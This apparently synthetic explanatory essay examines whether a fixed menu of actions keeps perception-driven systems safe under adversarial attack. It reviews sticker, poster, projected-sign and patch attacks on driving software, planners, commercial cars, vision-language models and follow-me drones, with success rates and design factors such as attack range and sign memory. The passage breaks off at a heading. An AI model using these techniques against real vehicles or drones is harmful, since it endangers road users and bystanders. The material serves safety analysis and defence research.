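# Fixed action menus and attacks on perception: how much safety the restriction buys

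## What a fixed menu of actions guarantees, and what it leaves open

Many automated systems choose their actions from a *menu*, a fixed list that stays the same whatever the system perceives. An emergency-braking system in a car either applies the brakes or doesn't. A collision-warning unit in an airliner tells the pilots to climb or to descend. A software agent that operates a computer for its user might be allowed to click only certain buttons. Engineers value menus because they limit what a fault can cause. For example, a braking system with no connection to the steering cannot steer the car into a wall, however badly its camera misreads the road.

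The restriction looks weaker when someone is trying to cause damage, because an attacker who controls part of what the system perceives may not need any action outside the menu. For example, hard braking is on the menu of every car, and it can kill on a motorway with a lorry close behind. In that situation it is a *harmful permitted action*, an action on the menu that does damage in the situation where the system takes it. How well a menu protects people therefore depends on how bad each permitted action can be and on the situations in which an attacker can make the system take it.

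Safety engineers encounter this problem even when there is no attacker. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in engineered systems, whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer that shifts a car into Park while the car is moving. Slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, describe a worse case in which a spacecraft's landing software mistook noise from sensors in the landing legs for touchdown and issued the normal command to cut the descent engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

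### From the scene to the action

A system that acts on what it perceives runs in a loop. A sensor turns a scene, such as a road or a web page, into data. A model, today usually a neural network, interprets the data and chooses an action, which changes the scene. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each round of this loop into state, observation, action and reward, and defines an attack on each. In the observation attack, the attacker substitutes a false observation and the system chooses its action from that, but the world then moves on from its *true* state. A sticker on a road sign does change the world, but it leaves the junction and the crossing traffic as they were, so for most purposes it belongs with the observation attacks.

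The usual tool is the *adversarial example*, an input altered so that a model misreads it. In the classic image version described by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the alteration is so slight that a person still recognises the picture, but the model assigns it to a class the attacker chose. The idea is older than modern neural networks. NIST traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. The name came about a decade later, when researchers discovered that deep image classifiers had the same weakness. Physical versions followed, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and stickers that made a classifier misclassify road signs.

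Physical attacks often use an *adversarial patch*, a printed or displayed pattern that covers only part of the scene but causes a misreading. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker designs the input with full knowledge of the target model. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker designs it on another model and then tries it on the target. A *hiding attack* makes a real object, such as a pedestrian in front of a car, go undetected, while an *appearing attack* makes the system detect an object that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), an early paper to use the terms "hiding attack" and "appearing attack", reported success rates of up to 92.4% against two common object detectors at camera distances of 1 to 25 metres.

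Newer models still have this weakness. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using only openly available models, then tested them on ten commercial systems, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. On average, 77.1% of attempts succeeded, compared with 36.2% for an earlier method that used the same open models. Letting the target model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. However, the researchers altered image files rather than objects in front of a camera. They judged success by the models' answers about the images, and no machine acted on those answers.

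NIST reports that researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Certified methods, which prove that bounded alterations cannot change a model's output, avoid this problem but reduce accuracy or require more computation. It is therefore prudent to assume that an attacker can cause some misreadings, and to examine how the rest of the system handles them.

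### Two guarantees

Let *s* be the real state of the world, and let *B(s)* be the set of observations an attacker can produce in that state, including the unaltered observation. The system's policy π maps each observation *o* to an action π(*o*) on the menu *M*. Let *c(s, a)* be the harm that results if the system takes action *a* in state *s*.

A *reachability guarantee* is an assurance that no input can make the system take an action outside the menu. It caps the harm at the worst thing on the menu:

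> *c(s, π(o)) ≤ max { c(s, a) : a ∈ M }* for every observation *o*.

A *triggering guarantee* is an assurance that the system takes a given action only when the real situation calls for it, even under a stated class of attacks. Write π(*B(s)*) for the set of actions that the attacker's observations can produce. Then the cap is

> *c(s, π(o)) ≤ max { c(s, a) : a ∈ π(B(s)) }* for every *o* in *B(s)*.

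Since π(*B(s)*) is a subset of *M*, the second cap cannot exceed the first. If the attacker can induce the worst action on the menu, the two caps are equal and the perception system adds nothing to worst-case safety.

The two guarantees also require different knowledge to verify. An engineer can often verify the first from the wiring, or from the list of commands the actuators accept, without knowing anything about the model or the attacker. The second requires a description of everything the attacker can do, *B(s)*, and knowledge of how the policy behaves under all of it, which is a lot to know about a neural network that takes camera input. The second guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can do something that *B(s)* leaves out.

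Both names are descriptive labels, not standard terms. Control theorists usually apply "reachability" to the *states* a system can get into, and a car that takes only actions from the menu can still reach a very bad state.

The set *B(s)* comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, let an adversary replace the state the agent perceives with any state in *B(s)*, typically a nearby one, such as a position within the error of a GPS receiver. (McMahan and colleagues use sets of observations, as in the formulas above.) For a policy designed without an attacker in mind, Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst loss of expected reward is at most

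> *α × max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))*, with *α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R*.

The maximum runs over all states *s* and all false states *ŝ* in *B(s)*. *D* is the total variation distance, which measures how much the probabilities of the agent's actions differ between *s* and *ŝ*. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the agent would never take the same action in both. *R* is the size of the largest single reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. The bound is attractive because it depends on how much the action probabilities change, so even a gross misreading causes no loss if it leaves them unchanged.

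The bound is numerically loose. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, α is about 19,800 *R*, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200 *R*. The theorem therefore adds information only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify a training method that keeps those shifts small, and the size of α matters less for that purpose.

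McMahan and colleagues show that, in most settings, the best attack on a known policy can be found in polynomial time, meaning the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. But finding even an approximately best defence is NP-hard once the attacker can corrupt observations, so no known method handles every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result over all possible environments, and a particular car or drone may well be easier to defend. Still, it suggests why designers look for protection that bypasses the perception problem, and a short menu of actions is the simplest protection of that kind.

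### A motorway with four options

Take an invented car with four options and two situations, and let harm run from 0 to 100.

| Real situation | Keep speed | Slow | Emergency stop | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway, lorry close behind | 0 | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

With all four options available, the menu caps harm at 100 in both situations, which is no protection. Banning the swerve lowers the cap on the clear road from 100 to 30, because the worst remaining option there is the emergency stop. With a pedestrian ahead, the cap stays at 100 because the worst option is keeping speed, and a car can't be useful without that option.

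The two rows correspond to the two kinds of attack. When the road is clear, the attacker wants an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a phantom pedestrian and stop so suddenly that the lorry behind hits it, for a harm of 30. When there is a real pedestrian, the attacker wants a hiding attack, which makes the car miss the pedestrian and drive on. Removing drastic manoeuvres from the menu helps against phantoms but not against hiding attacks, where the car does the damage by driving on as normal.

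A triggering guarantee would lower the worst case further. Suppose the designers, having banned the swerve, could prove that nothing an attacker shows the car on a clear road can set off the emergency stop. The attacker could then only make the car keep its speed or slow down, and the worst case would be 1. If they could also prove that no attack can keep the car from stopping for a pedestrian, the worst case when a pedestrian is present would be 0.

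Such proofs about a camera model are hard to come by, but there is a way round them. Give the car a radar that the attacker cannot influence. This is a *trusted input*, a measurement or instruction that the attacker is assumed unable to alter. Then add a *gate*, a check that removes actions from the menu according to the situation. If the radar registers something ahead, the gate allows only the stop; if it registers nothing, the gate bars the stop. With the swerve still banned, the worst cases are 1 on the clear road and 0 with the pedestrian, the same figures as before, and they hold even if the attacker has complete control of the camera. (Shields, which compute the permitted actions from a model of the surroundings, are a more elaborate form of gate.)

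The gate's safety depends on whether the radar can be trusted, because corrupted input can make the gate prevent a car from behaving well when it otherwise would have. If the attacker can plant a false echo on the clear road, the gate allows only the emergency stop, and the harm is 30 even when the camera has read the road correctly. If the attacker can hide the pedestrian from the radar, the gate blocks the only harmless option, and the least harm available is 60.

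### When the menu is enough by itself

The example points to a general condition. Choose a level of harm τ that counts as tolerable, and let *A* be the set of states in which the attacker is able to act. The menu is enough by itself exactly when

> *c(s, a) ≤ τ* for every *s* in *A* and every *a* in *M*.

In words, every option must be tolerable in every state where the attacker can act. If that holds, then whatever the attacker makes the system perceive, the option it chooses will be tolerable. If it fails, at least one option on the menu causes harm above τ in some state in *A*, and the menu does not stop the system from choosing it there. The assurance must then come from robust perception, a gate, or keeping the attacker away from such states. For example, a warehouse robot has a smaller *A* behind a locked fence than on a pavement, even though its menu is the same.

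In the motorway example with τ at 1, keeping speed and slowing are tolerable on the clear road, but only the emergency stop is tolerable when there is a pedestrian. No option is tolerable in both situations, so no menu passes, however short. With τ at 30, the emergency stop is the only option that passes in both, so a car with a safe menu can only make emergency stops.

This result doesn't depend only on the numbers chosen. Designers give a system perception because the right action varies with the situation, and where confusing one situation with another is dangerous, the condition fails almost by construction. It holds where the options differ in convenience but not in danger, as with a thermostat that can only choose temperatures between 18 and 22 degrees in an ordinary home. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, an adversary reduces an otherwise optimal policy to zero reward,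 while a policy that picks its actions at random loses nothing because it ignores its observations, though such a policy would be useless for most purposes.

Having one harmless option is not enough, because the condition covers every option and the attacker will aim for a different one. A harmless default is still useful because a gate can fall back on it in uncertain cases, but the two usual candidates, doing nothing and stopping, are often not harmless.

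Doing nothing can be unsafe because a hazard may already be approaching. In the STPA method, analysts check four ways a command can create a hazard: its absence, its presence, its timing or order, and its duration. In the motorway example, doing nothing means keeping speed, which has a harm of 0 in one row and 100 in the other.

Stopping is the standard fallback for automated cars. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot safely continue. According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), safety frameworks still centre on avoiding collisions and on slowing or stopping when uncertainty arises, which reduces the immediate risk of a crash.

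A substation fire in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the limits of that approach, with no attacker involved. The fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis halted, some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) relayed reports of stopped cars blocking emergency vehicles, and warned that in an earthquake or a flood hundreds of robotaxis could block them at once. A commentary at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, concluded that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that pausing in an active lane where no human driver would pause does not qualify.

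The episode also shows that the harm of an action can depend on what other cars do, which *c(s, a)* leaves out when it describes one vehicle. A single car that stops at a junction is a nuisance, but the harm of that stop grows with the number of other cars that stop at the same moment, and cars running the same software are likely to react alike to the same sight. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies freezing in place as a low-severity disruption, in contrast to "high-severity active hijacking" that takes a car off the road or off its route. That classification seems fair for one car in a simulator, but it is doubtful for a fleet of a thousand, about the size of Waymo's in San Francisco at the time.

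### Misreading, wrong action and harm

Experiments can test whether real systems come near these worst cases, but they measure different things under similar names. A *misreading* is an error in the model's account of the scene. A *wrong action* is a choice that the real situation does not call for. *Harm* is the damage that follows. An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, which may be a misreading, a wrong action or harm. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a survey, separates attacks that use a particular misreading to cause a particular failure from attacks that cause arbitrary misreadings, where researchers only observe what the car does afterward.

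The gap between the levels can be very large. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reproduced published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of cases overall. But no attack made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

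The car could still stop because the attacks worked best at long range, where missing the sign hardly mattered. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracking software drops an object only after a run of consecutive misses, so a few detections at the right distance were enough for the car to stop.

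When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, however, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The original rate of zero also depended on the car's tracking and braking settings. Under other settings, one of the unmodified attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average. Running a stop line is a wrong action, but the harm depends on who is crossing. A companion test therefore provides more direct evidence of harm, because its outcome was a simulated collision. In that test, which used patterned T-shirts that hide pedestrians, the existing attack caused a collision in about 47% of runs and the redesigned version in 82%.

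Distance matters just as much in newer work. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wearing printed patches went undetected by a surveillance-style camera, most reliably at 1 to 1.5 metres. That range matters for a door camera. It matters less for a car, because by the time a pedestrian is that close, the car has either braked long before or no longer has time to brake.

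*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on menus. It tested attacks on four driving planners that score a fixed set of candidate trajectories and drive the one with the highest score. Three of the four choose from between 4,096 and 16,384 ready-made paths. When an attacker with full knowledge of the planner altered the camera feed directly, one planner's collision rate in simulation rose from 11.3% to 50.7%, even though every path it chose was on the menu. Two of the planners include learned scores for collision risk, but they compute those scores from the same camera features that the attacker corrupts, so the scores can't replace a gate with a trusted input.

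Simulated patches on nearby vehicles were much weaker, and their apparent effect depends on the measure. On the planner DiffusionDrive, the patch had an attack success rate of 68.7%, while collisions rose from 1.3% to 13.6% of scenarios. A tenfold increase in collisions is serious, but far fewer scenarios ended in a collision than the success rate suggests. A patch of random texture, not designed as an attack, had a success rate of 44.8% on the same planner, with collisions at 2.2%. On another planner, the random patch had a success rate of 55.2%, and collisions fell slightly. Since an arbitrary pattern can score about 50%, the success rate is evidence of little more than the planner's output being sensitive to changes in its input.

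Simulated driving deviates a little even without an attack, so attacked runs need to be compared with an undisturbed run. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests driving models that reason in language, subtracts the deviation in the undisturbed run and counts an attack as successful only if the excess persists over several consecutive steps.

Even a careful measure of harm can miss damage if it counts only the immediate effects of each action. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used changing patterns on the back of the vehicle ahead to lead a simulated self-driving car off its route while the car kept obeying traffic rules. In 34 of 39 pairs of routes, the car ended up at the attacker's chosen destination. Each turn was a permitted action with almost no immediate harm, and a passenger might have noticed nothing. To account for this kind of attack, *c(s, a)* has to include everything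 an action can lead to later. The menu's cap on harm is then as high as the harm at the worst place the car can drive to.

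## Road signs: stickers, posters and commercial cars

Software that recognises traffic signs sorts the signs in the camera image into a short, fixed list of types, each with a set response, such as halting at the line, adopting a new speed limit or showing the driver a warning. An attacker cannot add to that list with a sticker or a poster. A placard with a written order has no effect on such a system either, although written orders can steer robots run by models that read text, as a later section describes. The reachability guarantee holds, so the danger is that an attack changes when the car makes each response.

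| Sign and response | Response to a sign that is not there | No response to a real sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign: brake to a halt | Sudden stop in moving traffic; the car behind may hit it | Car enters a junction in front of crossing traffic |
| Very low speed limit: slow down | Hard braking on a fast road | Speeding near homes or a school |
| High speed limit: speed up | Speeding on a slow street | Car drives slower than it may, mostly a nuisance |
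| Warning sign: alert the driver | Needless alert | Driver misses a reminder |

Only the warning sign is close to tolerable in every situation. The stop sign is dangerous in both columns, so an attacker can do damage either by making a false one appear or by hiding a real one. Low speed limits are nearly as bad. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which could make a car brake so suddenly that the one behind runs into it.

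Many cars respond to a road sign only by showing a symbol on the dashboard, and the driver decides what to do. This is safer than letting the car act on the sign itself, as long as drivers check the symbol against the road.

### From stickers to projected signs

The best-known attack on a road sign uses black and white stickers that look like graffiti. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put them on a real stop sign, and an image classifier misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They called the method Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) and presented it at a computer-vision conference in 2018. The stickers worked at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the laboratory, and in 84.8% of sampled frames when the researchers filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph.

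The researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so the classifier did not have to find it. With random crops, the stickers produced the 45 mph reading about 70% of the time. A real car must first find the sign in the scene with an object detector, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors.

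Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) soon answered that objection by adapting RP2 to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Outdoors, the new stickers hid a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames. The figure fell to 18.9% on Faster R-CNN, a detector the attack was not designed for. In an early appearing attack, stickers on a cupboard and an office wall made YOLO v2 detect stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. *Seeing isn't Believing*, cited earlier for its hiding and appearing attacks, also measured success by counting frames. None of these experiments included driving software, and the 2018 paper left open whether the attack could compromise a complete control system.

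Press reports sometimes skipped that question. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* said the sticker study had set an automated car in motion at a stop sign, when a classifier had mislabelled recorded images. The article's main story did involve a real car, which researchers at the security company McAfee had misled with tape on a sign. The article added that the same method failed on newer versions of Tesla's Model S and Model X, an early hint that an attack that works on one commercial car may not work on another.

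Other researchers projected whole signs instead of using stickers. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) used a drone with a projector to make the Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, issue a false notification. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a demonstration on a narrow university street, where a sign projected onto a building changed the speed limit shown to the driver of a Renault from 30 to 90 km/h. The car did not speed up, because this system can only inform the driver. Ben Nassi, a member of the team, was also lead author of *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), which examined whether driver-assistance systems react to "phantoms", split-second images of signs or other objects that are not physically there.

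The software reads a phantom sign correctly, as a person would, but mistakenly treats the picture as a sign that applies to the road. A phantom is therefore not an adversarial example in the usual sense. A more accurate classifier doesn't help against it, and neither does a proof that a small patch cannot change the classification (covered in a later section). *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose defence against hidden signs appears below, excludes phantoms from its scope and suggests checking separately whether the object exists or makes sense in its surroundings.

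### Thirty combinations on four cars

Ningfei Wang, who led the 2023 simulations of hidden stop signs described in the previous section, also led the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2025 NDSS security conference paper, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They do not say which result belongs to which model, but all four come from the 15 best-selling US brands.

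Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, which makes five pairings of car and sign (one car, C2, recognises both). The researchers tried three published hiding attacks on each pairing: the detector version of RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack called FTE. Because the cars' software is secret, they had to use transfer attacks, designing each one on two openly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogate models. This gave 30 combinations of pairing, attack and surrogate model.

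The researchers ran the tests on sunny afternoons on the roof of an empty parking structure. They drove each car past the sign at 5 mph, the speed limit there, and repeated every combination three times. They counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car failed to display the sign before passing it. For the 25 mph sign, they checked the display as the car went by, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

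| Hiding attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The two were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack designed on YOLO v5, and both hid the stop sign from C2. Each failed when designed on the other surrogate model. FTE had the best record in the original papers, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars here.

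The figures of 51.6% and 6.67% are not directly comparable. The original papers measured the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while this test measured the share of whole drives in which the car never displayed it in time. A single correct detection can be enough for the car to display the sign, even when the attack fools the detector in most frames, so the second figure would probably be lower even if the cars used the same detectors as the papers.

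Three runs are also weak evidence about any one combination. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The 28 failures are more convincing together, because an attack that worked half the time would fail all three runs only one time in eight. It seems safe to conclude that these attacks do not work on commercial cars in general, but two attacks from the open literature hid a stop sign from C2 every time.

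### A memory for signs

Wang and colleagues looked for the reason the attacks did so badly and found that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. The researchers call the longer storage *spatial memorisation* because it lasts until the car passes the sign's position, however long that takes.

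This memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose there are *m* such moments and the attack fools the car at each one independently with probability *p*. Then

> hiding succeeds with probability *pᵐ*, and appearing succeeds with probability *1 − (1 − p)ᵐ*.

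With ten moments and *p* at 0.5, a hiding attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time and an appearing attack about 99.9%. Counting frames would score both attacks at 50%.

The paper turns this into two metrics, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing. Let *d* be the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, divided into *n* equal stretches, and let *fᵢ* be the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch *i*. The car travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to store a sign, so it gets *m = d/(v × t)* chances. The metrics are

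> *SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)*
>
> *SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)*

When the frame rates are equal, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, because an attack that works at every chance also works at least once. The largest gap the paper calculates is 93.8 percentage points, for five chances with *p* at 0.5, where hiding attacks succeed 3.1% of the time and appearing attacks succeed 96.9% of the time.

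Published attacks rate differently under these metrics than by frame count, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames, but its SysHA was 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The appearing attack from the same paper succeeded in fewer frames than the hiding attack, but its SysAA was 87.6%. On detectors they were not designed for, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

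These figures probably exaggerate the gap between hiding and appearing attacks. The formulas treat each moment as independent, but neighbouring frames show the same pattern in the same light at almost the same size, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, both attacks would succeed with probability *p* and there would be no gap. Real cars presumably fall somewhere in between. Appearing attacks are at least as easy as hiding attacks whatever the correlation, but the 93.8-point gap assumes that the moments are independent.

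Memory doesn't explain the pattern across the four cars either. C1 has no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and both successful attacks were on C2, which has it. C1 may use a detector that these attacks don't transfer to. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor, and they could not inspect the software to find others.

They also tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their results can't show whether appearing attacks are easier, as predicted. Ma and colleagues provided some evidence in 2025. They printed 60 cm posters that look like logos or street art but that detectors take for signs. Of 121 people shown images of various attacks and real signs, 21% thought these posters contained a real sign. The team drove two commercial cars from leading brands past the posters ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of runs,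 the display showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign. The contrast with 6.67% in the four-car test is in the direction the theory predicts, but the attack, cars and signs also differed, so memory can't explain all of it.

For a car with a fixed action menu, this asymmetry matters more than the average success rate of attacks. If the car remembers signs, an attacker will find it harder to suppress a response but easier to trigger one, which makes the car safer at junctions and less safe on fast roads. A designer could require several detections before the car stores a sign, but that would weaken the protection against attacks that hide signs.

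### From a misread sign to a missed stop

Researchers disagree about how often a misread sign would lead to a crash. In the 2023 simulations, the original attacks never made the simulated car run a stop sign, but versions redesigned around braking distances often did. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the original attacks' failure as a reason to test on real hardware, with the car's reactions affecting what it sees next.

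Speed explains much of the disagreement. In the 2023 simulations by Wang and colleagues, the most effective version of the redesigned attack on the YOLO v5 detector caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car needs more room to brake, so it must detect the sign from farther away, where the printed patterns worked best. At 35 mph the braking distance is around 20 metres, and the attack hid the sign about 98% of the time at distances of 20 to 35 metres.

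The commercial cars passed the signs at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with about two seconds at 35 mph, so it has far more chances to store the sign. If a hiding attack fools the car at 90% of moments and storing a sign takes one second, the SysHA formula gives a success rate of 24% at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. The low speed in the rooftop test therefore made hiding attacks harder, and some of the 28 failed combinations might do better on an ordinary road. Appearing attacks are less likely to succeed at higher speeds. One that works at only 10% of moments would succeed 76% of the time at 5 mph and 18% at 35 mph.

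The rooftop test also used a success criterion that suits only low speeds. It counted a hiding attack as a failure if the stop sign appeared on the display at any point before the car passed it. A car travelling at 5 mph can stop almost at once, but at 30 mph its braking distance is about 15 metres, so it could not stop in time if it first detected the sign at 8 metres.

SysHA has the same weakness, since it counts detections over the full 30 metres. At 30 mph, with the paper's frame rates for the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack, the formula gives a success rate between 0.1% and 70%, depending on how quickly the car stores a sign. If it counts only detections between 30 and 15 metres, which would still be in time, the rate is at least 94%. The metric predicts well whether the sign will appear on a display, but it can badly understate the danger at a junction.

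On the other hand, the simulated car in the 2023 study dropped signs from memory much sooner than real cars do. Even at the longest setting the researchers tried, it dropped a sign after 40 missed frames, about two seconds for a common camera. Three of the four commercial cars kept a sign for at least a minute. A car like that would stop for a sign it had detected clearly at long range, even if a patch hid the sign from then on. Memory cannot help if the patch hides the sign until the car is too close to stop, which is the goal of the redesigned attacks.

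Newer simulations reproduce the effect of speed. Wu and colleagues put a patch from the redesigned family on a stop sign and had a simulated car approach it at 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short window, including two in a row. It stopped safely at every speed without the patch, but with the patch, missed stops rose quickly with speed and exceeded half at 40 km/h under one setting of the patch's brightness. The car missed more than 10% of its stops even when the patch was fully matched to the surrounding light, which weakens the attack.

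Their outdoor measurements are more reassuring. With a printed patch on a real sign, an ordinary detector still detected the sign without trouble between 20 and 12 metres, because the camera could not resolve the pattern at that range. The patch then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all of them between 8 and 4. A car following the rule from the simulation would have started to brake before the patch took effect, and so would a car with a memory for signs. The test covered only one patch and one camera, but it shows how much a simulation's result can depend on the range at which the simulated patch works.

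Wu and colleagues propose a defence that generates a new set of slightly different detectors as the car drives, so that a patch designed for one is less likely to fool the others. In a separate test with footage from a car at 20 km/h, the defence cut the share of frames in which the patches worked from 72–76% to 22–35%. Because the car needs only a few detections to stop, the version that runs continuously had no missed stops at any speed in the simulation. This is strong experimental evidence about one response, but not a triggering guarantee.

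Evidence on wrongly triggered stops is thinner. Ma and colleagues also tested their false stop sign in a driving simulator, counting unnecessary stops but not collisions. Their poster caused a stop in all ten trials, while three earlier appearing attacks caused none. The difference came mainly from range: the new poster fooled the detector from as far as 30 metres away, while an older attack worked only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the car's decision. Even if an appearing attack needs to succeed only once, it must do so early enough for the car to act on it.

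Bouzidi and colleagues, whose attacks on complete driving planners are described in the previous section, found that the planner DiffusionDrive left an unsafe margin of time before a possible collision in 22.8% of cases with patches in the scene, up from 4.9% without them. This result makes it hard to argue that planning software reliably compensates for errors in perception, although it is not direct evidence about road signs.

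The two commercial-car studies, on hiding and on appearing attacks, judged success by the display and did not measure braking or acceleration, so they do not show what a car that acts on signs by itself would have done. Wang and colleagues tested only in bright sunshine, and they did not try to get one sign recognized as another, which is what the original stickers did. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands based on tests of one model from each of four brands. The McAfee test suggested that cars of the same brand can differ.

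The rooftop signs were not on any map either. On a public road, a car could check what its camera detects against a map of known stop signs, which a sticker cannot alter. If allowed to override the camera, the map could make the car stop at a listed junction even when the camera misses the sign, and could prevent it from stopping suddenly for a stop sign on a motorway. Roadworks and new junctions would need exceptions, which an attacker might exploit. For 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the system uses anything besides the camera.

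## Follow-me drones drawn towards a patterned umbrella

A car responds to a stop sign once, so the harm depends mostly on that decision. A drone that follows a person decides many times a second whether to fly forwards, backwards, up or down, and hardly any of those decisions matters by itself. Its menu contains only ordinary flight commands within a speed limit, but in *FlyTrap*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS conference, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a patterned umbrella to draw such drones within reach of a net and to make some of them crash.

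### How the drone keeps its distance

The user draws a box round a person on the controller's screen. The drone's tracker, a neural network, stores that image as a template, looks for the best match in each new frame and draws a box round it. The control software flies the drone to keep the box centred in the picture and at its original size. The drone moves forwards if the box shrinks and backs away if it grows.

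Box size can stand for distance because objects look smaller when they are farther away. In a simple camera model, an object of height *s* at distance *d* has a height in the image of

> *p = f × s / d*,

where *f* is the focal length. The software never needs to work out *d*. Holding *p* constant also holds *d* constant, provided that the box always surrounds the same object. Xie and colleagues describe this as the most widely used way to control distance in such drones.

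The person the drone is following opens the umbrella towards it, and the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the pattern. The box would shrink in the same way if the person moved away, so the drone flies closer. The pattern contains no words, unlike the printed commands that can steer some drones run by language models (covered in a later section). Many earlier attacks made trackers lose their target, but an operator can then select it again. This attack has to keep the tracker's confidence score high, because the control software ignores boxes with low scores.

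If the tracker locks on to a part of the pattern with height *s′*, the drone advances until that part looks as tall as the person did from the starting distance *d₀*. It therefore stops at

> *d = d₀ × s′ / s*.

A printed figure one third as tall as the person would bring a drone from 12 metres to 4, and no closer. To bring it all the way to the umbrella, the part that the tracker selects must keep shrinking as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues designed some of their patterns to do this by simulating the closer views during optimisation, a method they call progressive distance-pulling.

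The paper proves a similar formula for lengths but applies it loosely, to a measure of success based on areas. A box with half the area is still 71% as tall, so with an umbrella the size of the person, it would bring the drone to 71% of its starting distance, not half as the paper suggests.

### From video to flight

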